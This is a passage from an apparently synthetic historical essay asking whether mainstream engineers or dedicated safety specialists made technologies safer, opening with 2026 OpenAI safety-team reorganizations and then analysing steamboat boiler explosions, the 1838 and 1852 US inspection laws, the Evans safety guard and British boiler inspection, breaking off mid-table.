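# Who made technology safer: mainstream engineers or safety specialists, from steam boilers to AI labs

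## What the question asks and how history can answer it

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, employ many people to make the models more powerful and a smaller number to keep them from doing harm. The safety staff test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and work on alignment, which means getting models to pursue what their developers and users intend. Each lab must decide whether to spread its safety staff among the teams that build the models, gather them in a separate team with its own head, or do some of each.

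People who argue about this choice often end up arguing about the history of engineering. One camp holds that ordinary engineers make machines safe by making them work well, and that AI will become safe the way turbojets did. The other holds that builders neglect rare disasters, and that machines became safe because inspectors, accident investigators and safety engineers looked for hazards. The records from two centuries of boiler explosions, bridge collapses and aircraft crashes are enough to test at least some of these historical claims.

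The choice came up at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left as the company merged its safety and research teams under one leader. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics answered that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product.

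In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, and had given biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for these risks all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives both accounts and the case for each arrangement. Warnings filed with a central team can be ignored, and its members work less closely with the models than the engineers do. If the work is spread out, no single team sees all the risks, and outsiders can't easily tell who was supposed to call a halt. The matter was still unsettled in mid-August, when Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) relayed a report of a "messy reorganization" among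 the teams overseeing alignment for the company's most powerful models.

Chen and his critics are mostly talking about different jobs. Chen wants safety staff to influence a model while its builders are still designing it. The critics want someone who can refuse to release it. Both could be right, which is one reason to define "making a technology safer" carefully before asking who did it.

### Two groups and four jobs

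A mainstream engineer is someone whose main job is to make a technology work, perform and sell. Examples include the people who built steamboat engines and boilers on the Mississippi in the 1830s, and capabilities researchers and engineers at AI labs. A safety specialist is someone whose main job is to prevent harm from a technology. Safety specialists include inspectors, accident investigators, safety engineers and alignment researchers.

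Another way to define safety specialists is by their aim. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define AI safety this way in *What Is AI Safety?*, arguing that a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They reject a narrower view on which AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is and recommend ways to reduce the total risk. Their definition may well be the right one for deciding which research to fund, but using it to sort people would settle the historical dispute in advance. A boiler-maker who uses thicker plate is trying to prevent an explosion, so if everyone with that aim counts as a specialist, specialists get credit for every safety improvement. Many inspectors and investigators also trained as engineers, so counting people by their training could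 give mainstream engineers all the credit instead. Defining specialists by their use of safety engineering methods would exclude a boiler inspector of 1870 who had never heard of a hazard analysis.

Sorting people by main job avoids these problems, but some people don't fit neatly into either group. They count under the job they were doing at the time. A boiler-maker who founds an inspection body is a mainstream engineer while making boilers and a safety specialist once inspecting them. A bridge designer whom a client hires to check another firm's drawings is a safety specialist during the check, even if they go back to designing bridges the following week. This rule ignores where people learned their skills. The boiler-maker turned inspector knows where plates crack from years of riveting them, but the mainstream gets no credit for that knowledge. Legislators, judges, campaigners and grieving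 families appear often but belong to neither group.

An invented case shows why the word "safer" needs the same care. Several firms sell paraffin heaters, some of which set fire to houses. A fire investigator examines forty burnt heaters and finds that the fuel cap works loose as the metal warms. A designer at one firm draws a locking cap, and a test laboratory heats and shakes samples of the new model before it goes on sale. The other firms keep the old cap, which is cheaper, until insurers refuse to cover shops that stock heaters with it. Fires then fall by 90 percent.

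Who made the heaters safer? The investigator, the designer, the laboratory and the insurers each have a claim, because each did a different job:

- Diagnosis is finding out why accidents happen or could happen.
- The remedy is the design, device or practice that removes or reduces the cause.
- Checking is testing whether a particular product is safe, before or during use.
- Adoption is getting everyone to use the remedy, through custom, insurance, a code or law.

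If the designer's employer had hired the investigator, the diagnosis would have come from embedded safety work, which is done inside the teams that build the product. The laboratory's tests are an independent check only if its staff are competent, did not work on the design and do not report to the firm's managers. Who does the safety work and where they sit in the organisation are therefore separate questions, and an AI lab deciding where to put its safety staff needs to answer both.

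Real cases are less clear-cut. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States* (2001) describes how American railways reduced deaths among their freight crews. Men had to step between moving wagons to couple them, and ride on the wagons to work the brakes. In the 1880s a small group of regulators, workers and managers began to campaign for better equipment. George Westinghouse adapted his passenger air brake to long freight trains in about 1887, and Ely Janney developed an automatic coupler around the same time. In 1889 and 1890 a new federal agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, published its first accident statistics, which showed the scale of the danger. Congress required the equipment by law in 1893.

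Westinghouse and Janney clearly supplied the remedy. It is harder to say who diagnosed the danger, because any brakeman could have explained it and the statisticians mainly showed how large it was. Adoption could be credited to either the railways or the law. The railways had begun fitting the new brakes and couplers after 1888, five years before the law, because the equipment also raised productivity. A supporter of either camp could therefore give an account that is true but incomplete.

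### Counting accidents against use

A technology that spreads will usually cause more accidents even while each use of it becomes less dangerous. The total therefore says little about whether engineers have improved the machine. For that one needs the accident rate per exposure, exposure being the amount of use:

accident rate = number of accidents ÷ amount of use

Aldrich gives the example of a factory where 450 workers each work 2,000 hours a year. If ten of them are injured that year, the rate is 10 injuries ÷ 900,000 hours, or 11.1 injuries per million hours worked.

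American roads show how far a total and a rate can part company. The figures come from FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a table from the Federal Highway Administration:

- 1936: 36,126 deaths ÷ 252,128 million vehicle-miles = 14.33 deaths per 100 million miles
- 2024: 39,254 deaths ÷ 3,294,031 million vehicle-miles = 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles

Deaths rose by about 9 percent while the rate fell by 92 percent, because Americans drove thirteen times as far. For 2025, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* estimates 36,640 deaths, almost the same number as in 1936, and a rate of 1.10.

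The answer depends heavily on the denominator. The same federal table gives deaths per thousand miles of road, and that rate improved by only about 16 percent between 1936 and 2024, because traffic grew far more than the road network. Deaths per mile driven is the better measure here because the risk of a crash comes from travelling. The choice is less obvious for other technologies. Steamboat risk, for example, could be measured per voyage, per passenger-mile or per hour under steam.

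Even a well-chosen rate can fall without anyone fixing anything, because accidents may not rise in proportion to use. If traffic doubles and deaths rise by half, the rate drops by a quarter, perhaps only because congestion slowed everyone down. A rate can also change because the definition of a death changes. Since 1976 the federal figures have left out people who die more than thirty days after the crash. This change is far too small to explain a fall of nine-tenths, but such changes can matter a good deal for older technologies, which have worse records.

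### Separating one cause from the others

A falling injury rate is still not enough to show whose work lowered it. Between 1926 and 1939, injury rates in American manufacturing fell by about 38 percent. Large firms had by then set up safety departments run by engineers, largely because new compensation laws had made injuries expensive. Those departments are one possible explanation for the decline, but Aldrich lists other changes from the same years that had little to do with them. Fewer workers were changing jobs, and new workers are the most likely to get hurt. Factories were switching to electric power, which improved the lighting and made the transmission of power to the machines less dangerous. An engineer who electrified a plant to raise output also made it safer, perhaps without thinking about safety.

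Rates also change when the technology doesn't. Between 2019 and 2020 the death rate on American roads rose from 1.11 to 1.34 per 100 million miles, though the cars were mostly the same. The pandemic had changed who was driving and how they drove.

The effect of a safety device is easier to see in the kind of accident it was meant to prevent than in the overall death rate. By Aldrich's figures, coupling cars killed 1.73 of every thousand American trainmen a year around 1889 and 0.78 in 1901, a fall of 55 percent. Deaths of trainmen from all causes fell much less over the same period, from 8.52 to 7.35 per thousand, and rose after 1895. In Britain, where the American law did not apply, coupling deaths fell by 21 percent. Some of the American improvement might therefore have come anyway, but the gap is wide enough that the new couplers probably explain a large part of it. These figures don't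 show how much of that part was due to Congress and how much to railway managers who wanted faster freight.

An experiment can show whether safety inspections prevent injuries, and California's safety regulator made one possible by picking some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower compensation costs. Because chance decided who got an inspector, the difference is good evidence that inspection itself prevented injuries. However, the study covered only one kind of checking in one state, and it depended on a regulator willing to choose at random.

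Safety measures such as steamboat inspections were not assigned at random, so the evidence for boilers, bridges and aircraft has to come from timing, from comparisons between places that adopted a remedy and places that did not, and from records of who found what and when. Such evidence can often show who devised a valve or drafted a code, but it is much weaker on how many lives each saved. Claims about who did the work therefore deserve more confidence than claims about how much it mattered.

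### Disasters, slow improvement and the choice of cases

The record is also distorted because people remember disasters more easily than gradual improvements. In 1900, about 300 of every 100,000 American miners of all kinds were killed at work each year; a century later the figure was about nine. No single date marks that change, and few people could name anyone responsible for it. In coal mines, explosions had been declining for years thanks to methods developed by the federal Bureau of Mines. Then six explosions in 1940 killed 276 men and finally led to federal inspection the next year. A history built around disasters would date the improvement from 1941, long after it began.

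Historical records cover some safety work better than others, and it's not obvious which camp this favors. Investigators and lawmakers are well documented because a disaster produces an inquiry with a named chairman and a published report. Mainstream engineers' decades of work on better steel and more precise machining left much less of a record. On the other hand, inventors take out patents and companies celebrate them, while an inspector who prevents an explosion by condemning a cracked boiler leaves only a line in a ledger.

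The best test is the history of five technologies: steam boilers, bridges, missiles and spacecraft, jet airliners, and the software that helps to fly aircraft. People already draw on these histories when they argue about newer technology. *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1994) used the boiler to examine dangerous software more than thirty years ago. Failures in these technologies can kill many people at once, so governments investigated them and kept records. The histories run from 1816 to the present, long enough for people to have tried several arrangements of builders and checkers. Aviation software is also included because it is closer to AI than a boiler is. It does not rust or crack, so when it fails the fault usually lies in the design or in what the designers were asked to build.

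All five technologies survived and became safer, so the sample is biased. The hydrogen passenger airship is not among them because the public and the airlines gave up on it. Looking only at survivors leads us to overestimate the chance that a dangerous technology will become safe. Survivors are also a poor guide to what success required. If every technology that became safe had inspectors, inspectors might have been essential, but the abandoned technologies might have had them too.

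Comparisons within a single technology partly correct this, because even the technologies that survived were less safe in some decades and countries than in others, which gives historians some failures to compare with the successes. Between the early 1890s and the early 1900s, the death rate in American soft-coal mines rose from 2.52 to 3.53 per thousand workers a year, while the British rate fell from 1.61 to 1.28.

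They do not remove another bias, which is that a technology whose first serious failure was too large to recover from would have left no record of accidents and improvements to study. Boilers burst and bridges fell one at a time, so after each accident people were still there to investigate it and improve other boilers and bridges.

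## Steamboat boilers in the United States, 1816 to 1860

On June 9, 1816, the steamboat *Washington* was making a trial run near Marietta, Ohio, when the end of a cylinder blew off and a column of scalding water killed several crew members. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, this was the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat. Over the next three decades, 185 boats blew up on the western rivers and 45 in the rest of the country. Estimates of the death toll up to 1848 range from about 2,200 to about 3,270.

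Boats on the Ohio and the Mississippi had to push against strong currents in very shallow water, so they needed powerful, light engines. High-pressure steam engines were both, and by the 1830s they were standard there. By the late 1850s, boilers were killing far fewer people per mile travelled. Mechanics, scientists and federal inspectors all helped lower the death rate, but historians disagree about how much each contributed.

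### How a boiler fails

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the typical western boiler as a wrought-iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick and a firebox at one end. Two wide tubes, called flues, carried hot gases from the fire through the water inside. A boat might carry seven such boilers side by side.

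Water under pressure boils at well above 212°F. When a boiler splits, the pressure drops and much of the overheated water turns to steam at once, which is why boilers exploded instead of merely leaking. Whether the shell splits depends on the stress in its plates:

stress = pressure × diameter ÷ (2 × plate thickness)

At 110 pounds per square inch, the iron in a boiler of the usual size carries a stress of 110 × 42 ÷ 0.5, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. By the mid-1850s some boats ran at 200 pounds, which raises the stress to 16,800. If corrosion then removes half the plate's thickness, the stress doubles to 33,600. The riveted seams are weaker than the plate, and many boilers were defective from the start. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, describes cracks at the rivet holes, poor iron with fraudulent quality stamps, and plate so thin that the boiler's sides could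 be seen to "pant" as the engine's valves opened and closed.

A boiler could also fail at an ordinary pressure if the water ran low. Iron weakens when red-hot, and only the surrounding water kept a flue cool. Steamboats typically ran with about one inch of water above the flues, compared with about fourteen in a locomotive. If the water fell below the top of a flue, the exposed metal softened and the boiler's pressure could crush it, blowing steam and boiling water over anyone nearby. A safety valve could not prevent this, because it opens only when the pressure is too high.

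Low water explains why boats so often exploded at or near a dock. The main engine drove the pump that fed the boilers, so the pump stopped when the engine did. Crews kept the fires going at landings because raising steam again took time, and the water boiled away without being replaced. Passengers crowding to one side made this worse by tilting the boat, which drained water through connecting pipes from the higher boilers into the lower ones and left flues bare. When the *Knoxville* blew up at a New Orleans wharf in December 1850, one of its boilers flew through the cabin of a neighbouring boat and landed in the ladies' cabin of another.

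### What the mechanics changed

Many of the people who improved these boilers were mainly trying to make the boats run better. The historian Louis Hunter, whom Langlois and colleagues quote at length, credited anonymous craftsmen, foremen and master mechanics with many small changes. They learned to machine a shaft to hundredths of an inch instead of sixteenths, and they altered boilers so a crew could clean one in three hours instead of six. Easier cleaning saved money and made boilers safer, because mud baked onto a flue keeps the water from cooling it.

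In the years just before 1852, improvements that bore directly on explosions came into wider use. Makers had used brittle cast iron for the flat ends of boilers, called heads, but around 1850 they worked out how to form them from wrought iron. At about the same time, a new kind of glass that steam did not cloud made it practical to fit a glass tube that showed the water level. Until then, engineers had opened small taps at different heights and judged whether water or steam came out, which is hard at high pressure because hot water flashes into steam as it escapes.

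The third improvement, and perhaps the most important, was the "doctor", a pump that could feed the boilers while the boat stood still. It removed the main reason for explosions at the dock. River engineers already knew from experience that low water was dangerous, so the pump's inventors did not need a theory of explosions.

### The Franklin Institute experiments

Few people on the rivers could say why low water in a boiler was dangerous, and several wrong explanations circulated. In February 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. He found that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, had already formed a committee on explosions but could not afford experiments. Ingham agreed to pay about $1,500 for them. *Invention & Technology*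 describes this as the first federal money for private research.

The committee included manufacturers such as the locomotive builder Matthias Baldwin. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy and chemistry in his twenties, ran the experiments, which lasted from 1831 to 1836. His group built a small glass boiler so that they could watch the water inside, and a larger iron one. They also blew up boilers in an abandoned quarry. Their results disposed of three popular theories:

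- Some engineers thought that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and that the hydrogen then exploded. Bache's group showed that the water did not decompose.
- Others thought that cold water pumped into very hot steam flashed into more steam and burst the boiler. The experimenters found that the pressure fell, and that it fell further the more water they added.
- Western steamboat men believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. In the quarry, the group raised the pressure gradually and the boiler burst anyway.

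The last result probably mattered most in practice, because an engineer who feared only sudden jumps in pressure had little reason to worry when the gauge rose slowly.

Meanwhile the chemist Walter Johnson measured how heat affected the strength of iron and copper, on a testing machine he had to design himself. The Institute sent Congress its report on explosions in 1836 and the one on materials in 1837. It recommended inspecting and certifying boilers, setting minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalizing those who broke them.

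The explosions report influenced Congress more than it did the river engineers. It appeared in instalments in the Institute's journal and in only 500 separate copies. Some engineers had served apprenticeships of just three months, and Captain Thomas Haldeman, an engineer, complained in 1830 that scarcely one in twenty could calculate the setting of a safety valve. Others could follow the science but distrusted it. Charles Hinman, a practical engineer, wrote in 1838 that he preferred to stay on "the shore of practical knowledge" and avoid theory.

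In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts from the report in one of his own reports and had 10,000 copies printed. The knowledge had already existed for thirteen years. Langlois and colleagues treat 1849 as the likely turning point in popular understanding of boilers. Even so, on the day the *Knoxville* blew up, its engineer turned down a pamphlet on explosions, saying that he understood his business.

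### The laws of 1838 and 1852

The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, but the House did not act until the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati on April 25. The number of dead is uncertain. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) gives 81, while Langlois and colleagues give 151. White argues that Congress acted because explosions were sudden and horrifying, and that Americans had not changed their minds about regulation in general.

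The 1838 law was weak. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, who had to look at each boiler twice a year but had no criteria for passing or failing it. Their only income was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, and even an honest inspector could learn little by looking at the outside of a boiler. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not pay damages.

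In August 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced this with a much stricter system for passenger boats. At least once a year inspectors had to fill each high-pressure boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the permitted working pressure. Cold water stores little energy under pressure, so a weak boiler leaks or splits during this hydrostatic test instead of exploding. The law limited a new boiler of the usual size to a working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, which meant a test at 165.

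The law also required boiler plate stamped with its quality and its maker's name, a water gauge and a steam gauge, and enough feed water to cover the flues by four inches "whether such vessel is in motion or not". Engineers needed a licence, which inspectors could revoke. Anyone who tampered with a safety valve or warning device risked a $200 fine and up to eighteen months in prison.

Enforcement was patchy. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that the inspectors in one district were too lenient with owners. In *The New Steamboat Law*, a letter printed in Scientific American, an engineer protested that the government had already replaced some of the best supervising inspectors with men who knew nothing about the work. Bernhardt found that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold boats to about 170 pounds, more than even the test pressure for a standard boiler.

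### Regulation or steady improvement

In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John G. Burke argued that an unregulated industry was failing to protect its passengers, and that public outrage and scientific advice pushed Congress into ever better regulation. Others have followed him. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, credits the two laws with transforming the industry and greatly reducing explosions and deaths.

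Langlois and colleagues doubted that the industry had been failing. They combined a corrected list of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled each year, which gave them an accident rate per exposure for 1825 to 1860. Averaging their yearly figures over longer periods gives these rates per 100 million person-miles:

| Years | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
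| 1825–29 | 4.4 | 24 |
| 1830–34 | 3.3 | 33 |
| 1835–38 | 2.3 | 29 |
| 1839–45 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 1846–52 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 1853–60 | 0.2 | 3 |

Explosions per mile fell by about 82 percent between the late 1820s and the years just before the 1852 law, so on this measure the system Burke saw as failing was improving quickly. Deaths fit his account better, since they did not clearly fall before 1838 and were slightly higher in 1846–52 than in the seven years before. Boats had become larger and more crowded, so each explosion could kill more people.

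Langlois and colleagues used a regression, which estimates how far each of several factors accounts for changes in a quantity, to separate the effects of the laws from the overall trend. They modeled the logarithm of the explosion rate using the passage of time, the age of the fleet, how crowded the boats were, and a marker for the 1852 law that is 0 up to 1852 and 1 afterwards. The marker's coefficient was −1.049, which means the explosion rate after the law was e^−1.049, or 0.35, times what the other factors would predict, a fall of about 65 percent. For deaths, the coefficient was −1.755, a fall of about 83 percent. Both results were statistically significant, but a similar marker for the 1838 law was never significant.

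The 1838 law looks more effective in the averages than in the regression, since the explosion rate more than halved after that year. But the rate was already falling, and inspections without a test seem unlikely to have had such a large effect. The shock of the *Moselle* explosion may have made crews more careful for a while.

As a further check, the three economists projected the trend of 1825 to 1851 forward, as if the second law had never passed, and compared it with what happened. The rates are again explosions per 100 million person-miles:

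| Year | Actual | Projected without the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 0.218 | 0.950 |
| 1854 | 0.476 | 0.812 |
| 1855 | 0.289 | 0.750 |
| 1856 | 0.127 | 0.636 |
| 1857 | 0.142 | 0.573 |
| 1858 | 0.180 | 0.558 |
| 1859 | 0.256 | 0.490 |
| 1860 | 0.216 | 0.373 |
| Sum | 1.904 | 5.142 |

The actual rates add up to 63 percent less than the projected rates. Multiplying each year's actual rate by the miles people travelled that year gives a total of about 47 explosions, compared with about 131 at the projected rates.

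The gap narrowed from 77 percent in 1853 to 42 percent in 1860, because the projected rate fell by more than half while the actual rate was almost the same in both years. The law may have brought forward improvements that the mechanics would have made anyway a few years later. Or the old trend may not have been able to continue for so long, in which case the projection understates what the law achieved.

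These numbers deserve some caution because they come from a first draft and rest on 36 yearly observations, only eight of them from after the law. The Chow test, which checks whether the pattern changed in 1852, appears to contain a sign error. Correcting it lowers the printed result from 5.31 to about 3.9, which is still above the threshold of 2.71, so the conclusion still holds. In the regression, crowding is linked to more explosions but has no clear link to deaths, where one would most expect it to matter. Bernhardt also reports that the 1993 dissertation by Denault, one of the three economists and the compiler of the data, found no provable effect of the inspection service.

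The most serious difficulty is that the doctor pump, the glass gauge and the wrought-iron head all came into use on the boats shortly before the law, so the marker for the law may include some of their effect. The marker had no significant effect when moved to 1848 or 1850, and a weaker effect at 1854 and 1856 than at 1852. That favours the law as the explanation, but there are too few observations to date the change to within a year or two. Boat ownership was also passing from large groups of partners to single owners, who had more reason to supervise their crews.

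*Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (The Waterways Journal, 2018) reports that steamboat deaths from all causes also fell after the 1852 law, with the total for the next eight years at 65 percent of the total for the preceding period. Western traffic was growing fast, so the death rate must have fallen further. This is a cruder measure of boiler safety because it includes fires and sinkings, which the law also addressed with rules on lifeboats, hoses and life preservers.

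The 1852 law probably prevented many explosions, though the 63 percent figure is best treated as a rough estimate. Burke was right that regulation worked, at least the second time, but safety had improved more without it than he suggested.

### The Evans safety guard

The laboratory work also produced a safety device. French law required factory boilers to carry plates of a lead and tin alloy that melted at a chosen temperature and let the steam out. Bache liked the plates because they responded to heat, and so could respond to an overheated flue when a safety valve would not. When he tested them, however, the steam pressure squeezed out the part of the alloy that melted first and left a sandy residue blocking the hole. He concluded that the alloy should sit inside a closed tube, where heat would reach it without exposing it to the steam pressure.

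Cadwallader Evans, whose father Oliver had pioneered the high-pressure engine, had already sketched something similar in 1832, mainly so that the metal could be reused. In his final version of 1850, a small impeller was set in a cup of alloy on top of a flue. If the flue overheated, the alloy melted and freed the impeller to turn, and a falling weight opened a valve. The engineer could then reset the device.

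The 1852 law required fusible alloy on the flues "in a suitable manner" without naming a device. The Treasury, which ran the inspection service, decided that this meant Evans's guard, and by 1855 it had put the device on hundreds of boats. Bernhardt uses the department's letters to describe what followed.

Treasury officials had reason to think the guard was necessary protection against careless engineers. Engineers often tied down safety valves to get more power, and the guard worked automatically, without depending on anyone's judgment. Haldeman, the captain who saw the *Knoxville* explode, wanted Congress to make the guard compulsory. William Gouge, a senior Treasury official who was not an engineer, defended it against the practical engineers. *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) describes Gouge as a newspaper editor and the author of several works on money and banking.

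The engineers called the guard a "humbug" and an "intolerable nuisance". They said the alloy became unreliable after repeated melting, and Evans's own long struggle with oxidised metal at the bottom of the tube gives this claim some support. They also resented losing control of their machinery, with some reason, because a boat that suddenly loses steam in a strong current can hit a rock or another boat. Bernhardt notes that many more passengers had drowned in such accidents than had died in boiler explosions. Cost had been another objection in the 1840s, when the best model sold for $75.

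An accident on the *West Wind* in 1842 shows how hard it was to settle the argument. The boat's guard went off four or five times on a trip up the Mississippi. The engineer reset it each time, then lost patience and fastened down its lever, and a flue collapsed. Supporters of the guard took this as proof that its alarms had been correct. But even if they were, the guard did not make the boat safe, because it went off so often that the engineer disabled it.

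The Treasury hired a chemist to produce a better alloy for the guard, and in 1859 an engineer was prosecuted in federal court for interfering with one. But by the early 1860s the inspectors, many of whom had been steamboat engineers themselves, had quietly let the guard fall out of use. The simpler idea behind it lasted longer. *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, a later compilation of the steamboat laws, still has a section on safety valves and fusible plugs.

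### Who did each job

River engineers and safety specialists both helped diagnose the explosions. The engineers knew that low water came before many of them, and Bache's group disproved false theories about why. Several of the group's members were manufacturers, but they count as safety specialists under the main-job rule because their job during the investigation was to prevent explosions. The federal government paid them, and boat owners had no say in their findings.

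The remedies that lasted came mostly from mainstream engineers. The doctor pump is the clearest example, because it prevented low water instead of reacting to it and also made the boat easier to run. The guard, which came from the specialists' laboratory, failed. Regulation could still prompt mainstream engineers to invent. Inventors patented hardly any steam gauges before 1850, but about thirty in the next ten years, after the law made gauges compulsory.

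Safety specialists inspected the boilers, but they did it well only after 1852. The inspectors of 1838 depended on the owners for their income and had no proper test. Their successors had a salary, a hydrostatic pump and the power to refuse a certificate. The law also required them to know boilers and engines from experience, so independent inspection relied on skills learned in mainstream engineering.

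Credit for getting safety measures adopted is harder to assign. Owners were fitting doctor pumps before any law required them, because the pumps paid for themselves. Licensing was different, because an owner who paid a high wage for a good engineer could lose business to an owner who hired a cheaper engineer. In 1852 steamboat owners pressed for licences and for inspections at government expense. Congress granted both and applied the minimum standard to every passenger boat. It did nothing about boilers on land, leaving their inspection to private bodies.

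## Boiler inspectors, insurers and the ASME code, 1854 to the 1920s

Factory boilers greatly outnumbered steamboat boilers, but for most of the nineteenth century the British and American governments did not regulate them. Private inspectors began to examine factory boilers in Manchester in 1855. They worked for associations of boiler owners, and later for insurance companies, but owners were free to ignore the inspectors. American engineers agreed on common design rules only in 1915, when the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its boiler code.

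### Fairbairn and the Manchester association

William Fairbairn made steam engines and boilers in Manchester from the 1830s. Many factories then used the Cornish boiler, which had one wide tube running through the water with the fire inside it. Steam pressure could crush a tube that wide, and only shallow water covered it. In 1844 Fairbairn and the engineer John Hetherington patented a boiler with two narrower tubes, which resisted crushing better, lay under deeper water and left room for a larger fire. According to the life of Fairbairn on Electric Scotland, this "Lancashire boiler" soon became the usual high-pressure boiler in the manufacturing districts.

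Coroners often asked Fairbairn to explain explosions at inquests. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes how poorly these inquests worked. A coroner could investigate only if someone had died, few jurors understood boilers, and it was unclear who should pay an expert witness. Fairbairn complained that juries almost always returned a verdict of accidental death.

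In 1866 a Leicester jury blamed a boiler explosion on steam breaking down into explosive gases, an idea that Bache's experiments in Philadelphia had disproved thirty years earlier. In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, Marten, chief engineer of a company that inspected and insured boilers, attributed the explosion to a manhole that had weakened the boiler's shell.

Fairbairn believed that ordinary mechanical faults caused boiler explosions and that a competent inspector could find most of these faults in time. He spent 1854 trying to persuade local manufacturers to pay for an inspector. In January 1855, 271 of the 635 steam users the organisers had invited founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association.

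Any firm within 35 miles of Manchester could join the association for £2, plus 30 shillings a year for each boiler. An inspector visited regularly and wrote a report, giving one copy to the owner and keeping the other on file. The association also advised members on saving fuel, so membership was useful even to owners whose boilers were sound.

Under the association's rules, the inspectors could only give advice. They could not order anyone to repair or stop a boiler, and responsibility stayed with the owner. Many people at the time thought owners would grow careless if someone else took responsibility for safety. Lancashire mill owners also already resented the government's factory inspectors, and Fairbairn said that another purpose of the association was to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

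### What an inspector could find

Whether inspection was worth paying for depended on why boilers exploded. In 1870 Marten analysed 219 British explosions from the previous four years, which had killed 315 people. He gave these causes:

- worn, corroded or burnt plates: 89
- bad construction, defective fittings or lack of repair: 69
- low water, scale, or flues set too high: 28
- excess pressure: 25
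- other or uncertain causes: 8

Low water had been a leading danger on the Mississippi, but British factory boilers more often failed through decay. They sat in brickwork, some for thirty years or more, where a small leak could eat away the plates unseen. At one works, the owners covered their boilers with ashes to keep the heat in, and damp and corrosive matter thinned the tops dangerously in less than two years.

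A pressure test like the one Congress had required for steamboats could miss this kind of damage. Marten knew of badly corroded boilers that had withstood twice their working pressure. He thought the only reliable method was to examine every part frequently, inside and out. This was possible only if the owner shut the boiler down and its builders had made the flues wide enough for a person to enter.

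Marten also sorted the 219 explosions by what might have prevented them. In 62 cases, only a periodic examination would have revealed the fault. Another 95 came from faulty construction or repair, and an attentive boiler-minder should have prevented 54. He believed that inspectors would have caught nearly all of these faults, but his employer sold inspections and so had an interest in that conclusion. A more cautious estimate is that inspection alone could have prevented the 62 cases, or 28 percent, and probably some of those caused by faulty construction.

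Fairbairn wanted the association to do research, but his colleagues preferred to stick to inspection, so he got a grant through the Royal Society and the British Association for the Advancement of Science. With two assistants, he put tubes of various sizes in a closed water bath and raised the pressure until they collapsed. The results, which he presented in 1858, showed that a long tube collapses at a lower pressure than a short one. Boiler-makers had been building long tubes without any sound rule for their strength.

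His remedy was to fix stiff iron rings around the tube. Two rings on a 24-foot tube made it behave like three 8-foot tubes, without shortening the boiler. The rings were simple and worked, but in 1866 Marten found that many makers still left them out. At more than one works, the owners still thought rings unnecessary even after boilers in the same row had collapsed one after another.

### Insurers and Parliament

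At first the association paid nothing if a boiler it had inspected blew up. Some steam users disliked this, and in 1859 a rival, the Steam Boiler Assurance Company, began to offer inspection and insurance together. The association objected that insurance would make owners careless. It then lost business, and in 1864 it introduced a guarantee that was effectively insurance. By the 1870s the guarantee was worth £300 a boiler.

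The sums insured were often too small to make insurers inspect boilers carefully, even though a company that missed a crack had to pay for the damage. Bartrip found that some owners took out a policy for about £100 simply to get a cheap inspection, and that insurers with so little at stake sometimes didn't inspect at all.

Insurers also had little power over a stubborn client. Charles Thompson, chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company, told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that his company could only refuse to renew a policy. He knew of defective boilers that had stayed in use after the company dropped them, sometimes with disastrous results. His colleague Henry Hiller said that many clients would not stop production for a full examination, so the company had to cancel the policy or inspect only the outside of the boiler.

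The private bodies were more effective at keeping the state out of boiler inspection. In 1869 three members of Parliament introduced a bill for compulsory inspection under rules set by the Board of Trade, a government department. Directors of one insurance company went to London to lobby against the bill, and its sponsors withdrew it without a debate. The House of Commons then set up a committee on boiler explosions, whose chairman also sat on the Manchester association's committee. In 1871 the Commons committee decided that compulsory inspection would weaken owners' sense of responsibility.

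Parliament finally passed a Boiler Explosions Act in 1882. Its sponsor, Hugh Mason, had succeeded Fairbairn as president of the Manchester association. The law required notice of every explosion, fatal or not, and allowed the Board of Trade to order an inquiry. It did not require preventive inspections, nor did it require boiler-minders to hold a certificate, which trade unions had been demanding since 1875.

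### Why British deaths fell

Bartrip's figures show 104 recorded explosions in the 1840s and 483 in the 1860s. They are easier to compare with later years as annual averages:

| Years | Explosions per year | Deaths per year | Deaths per explosion |
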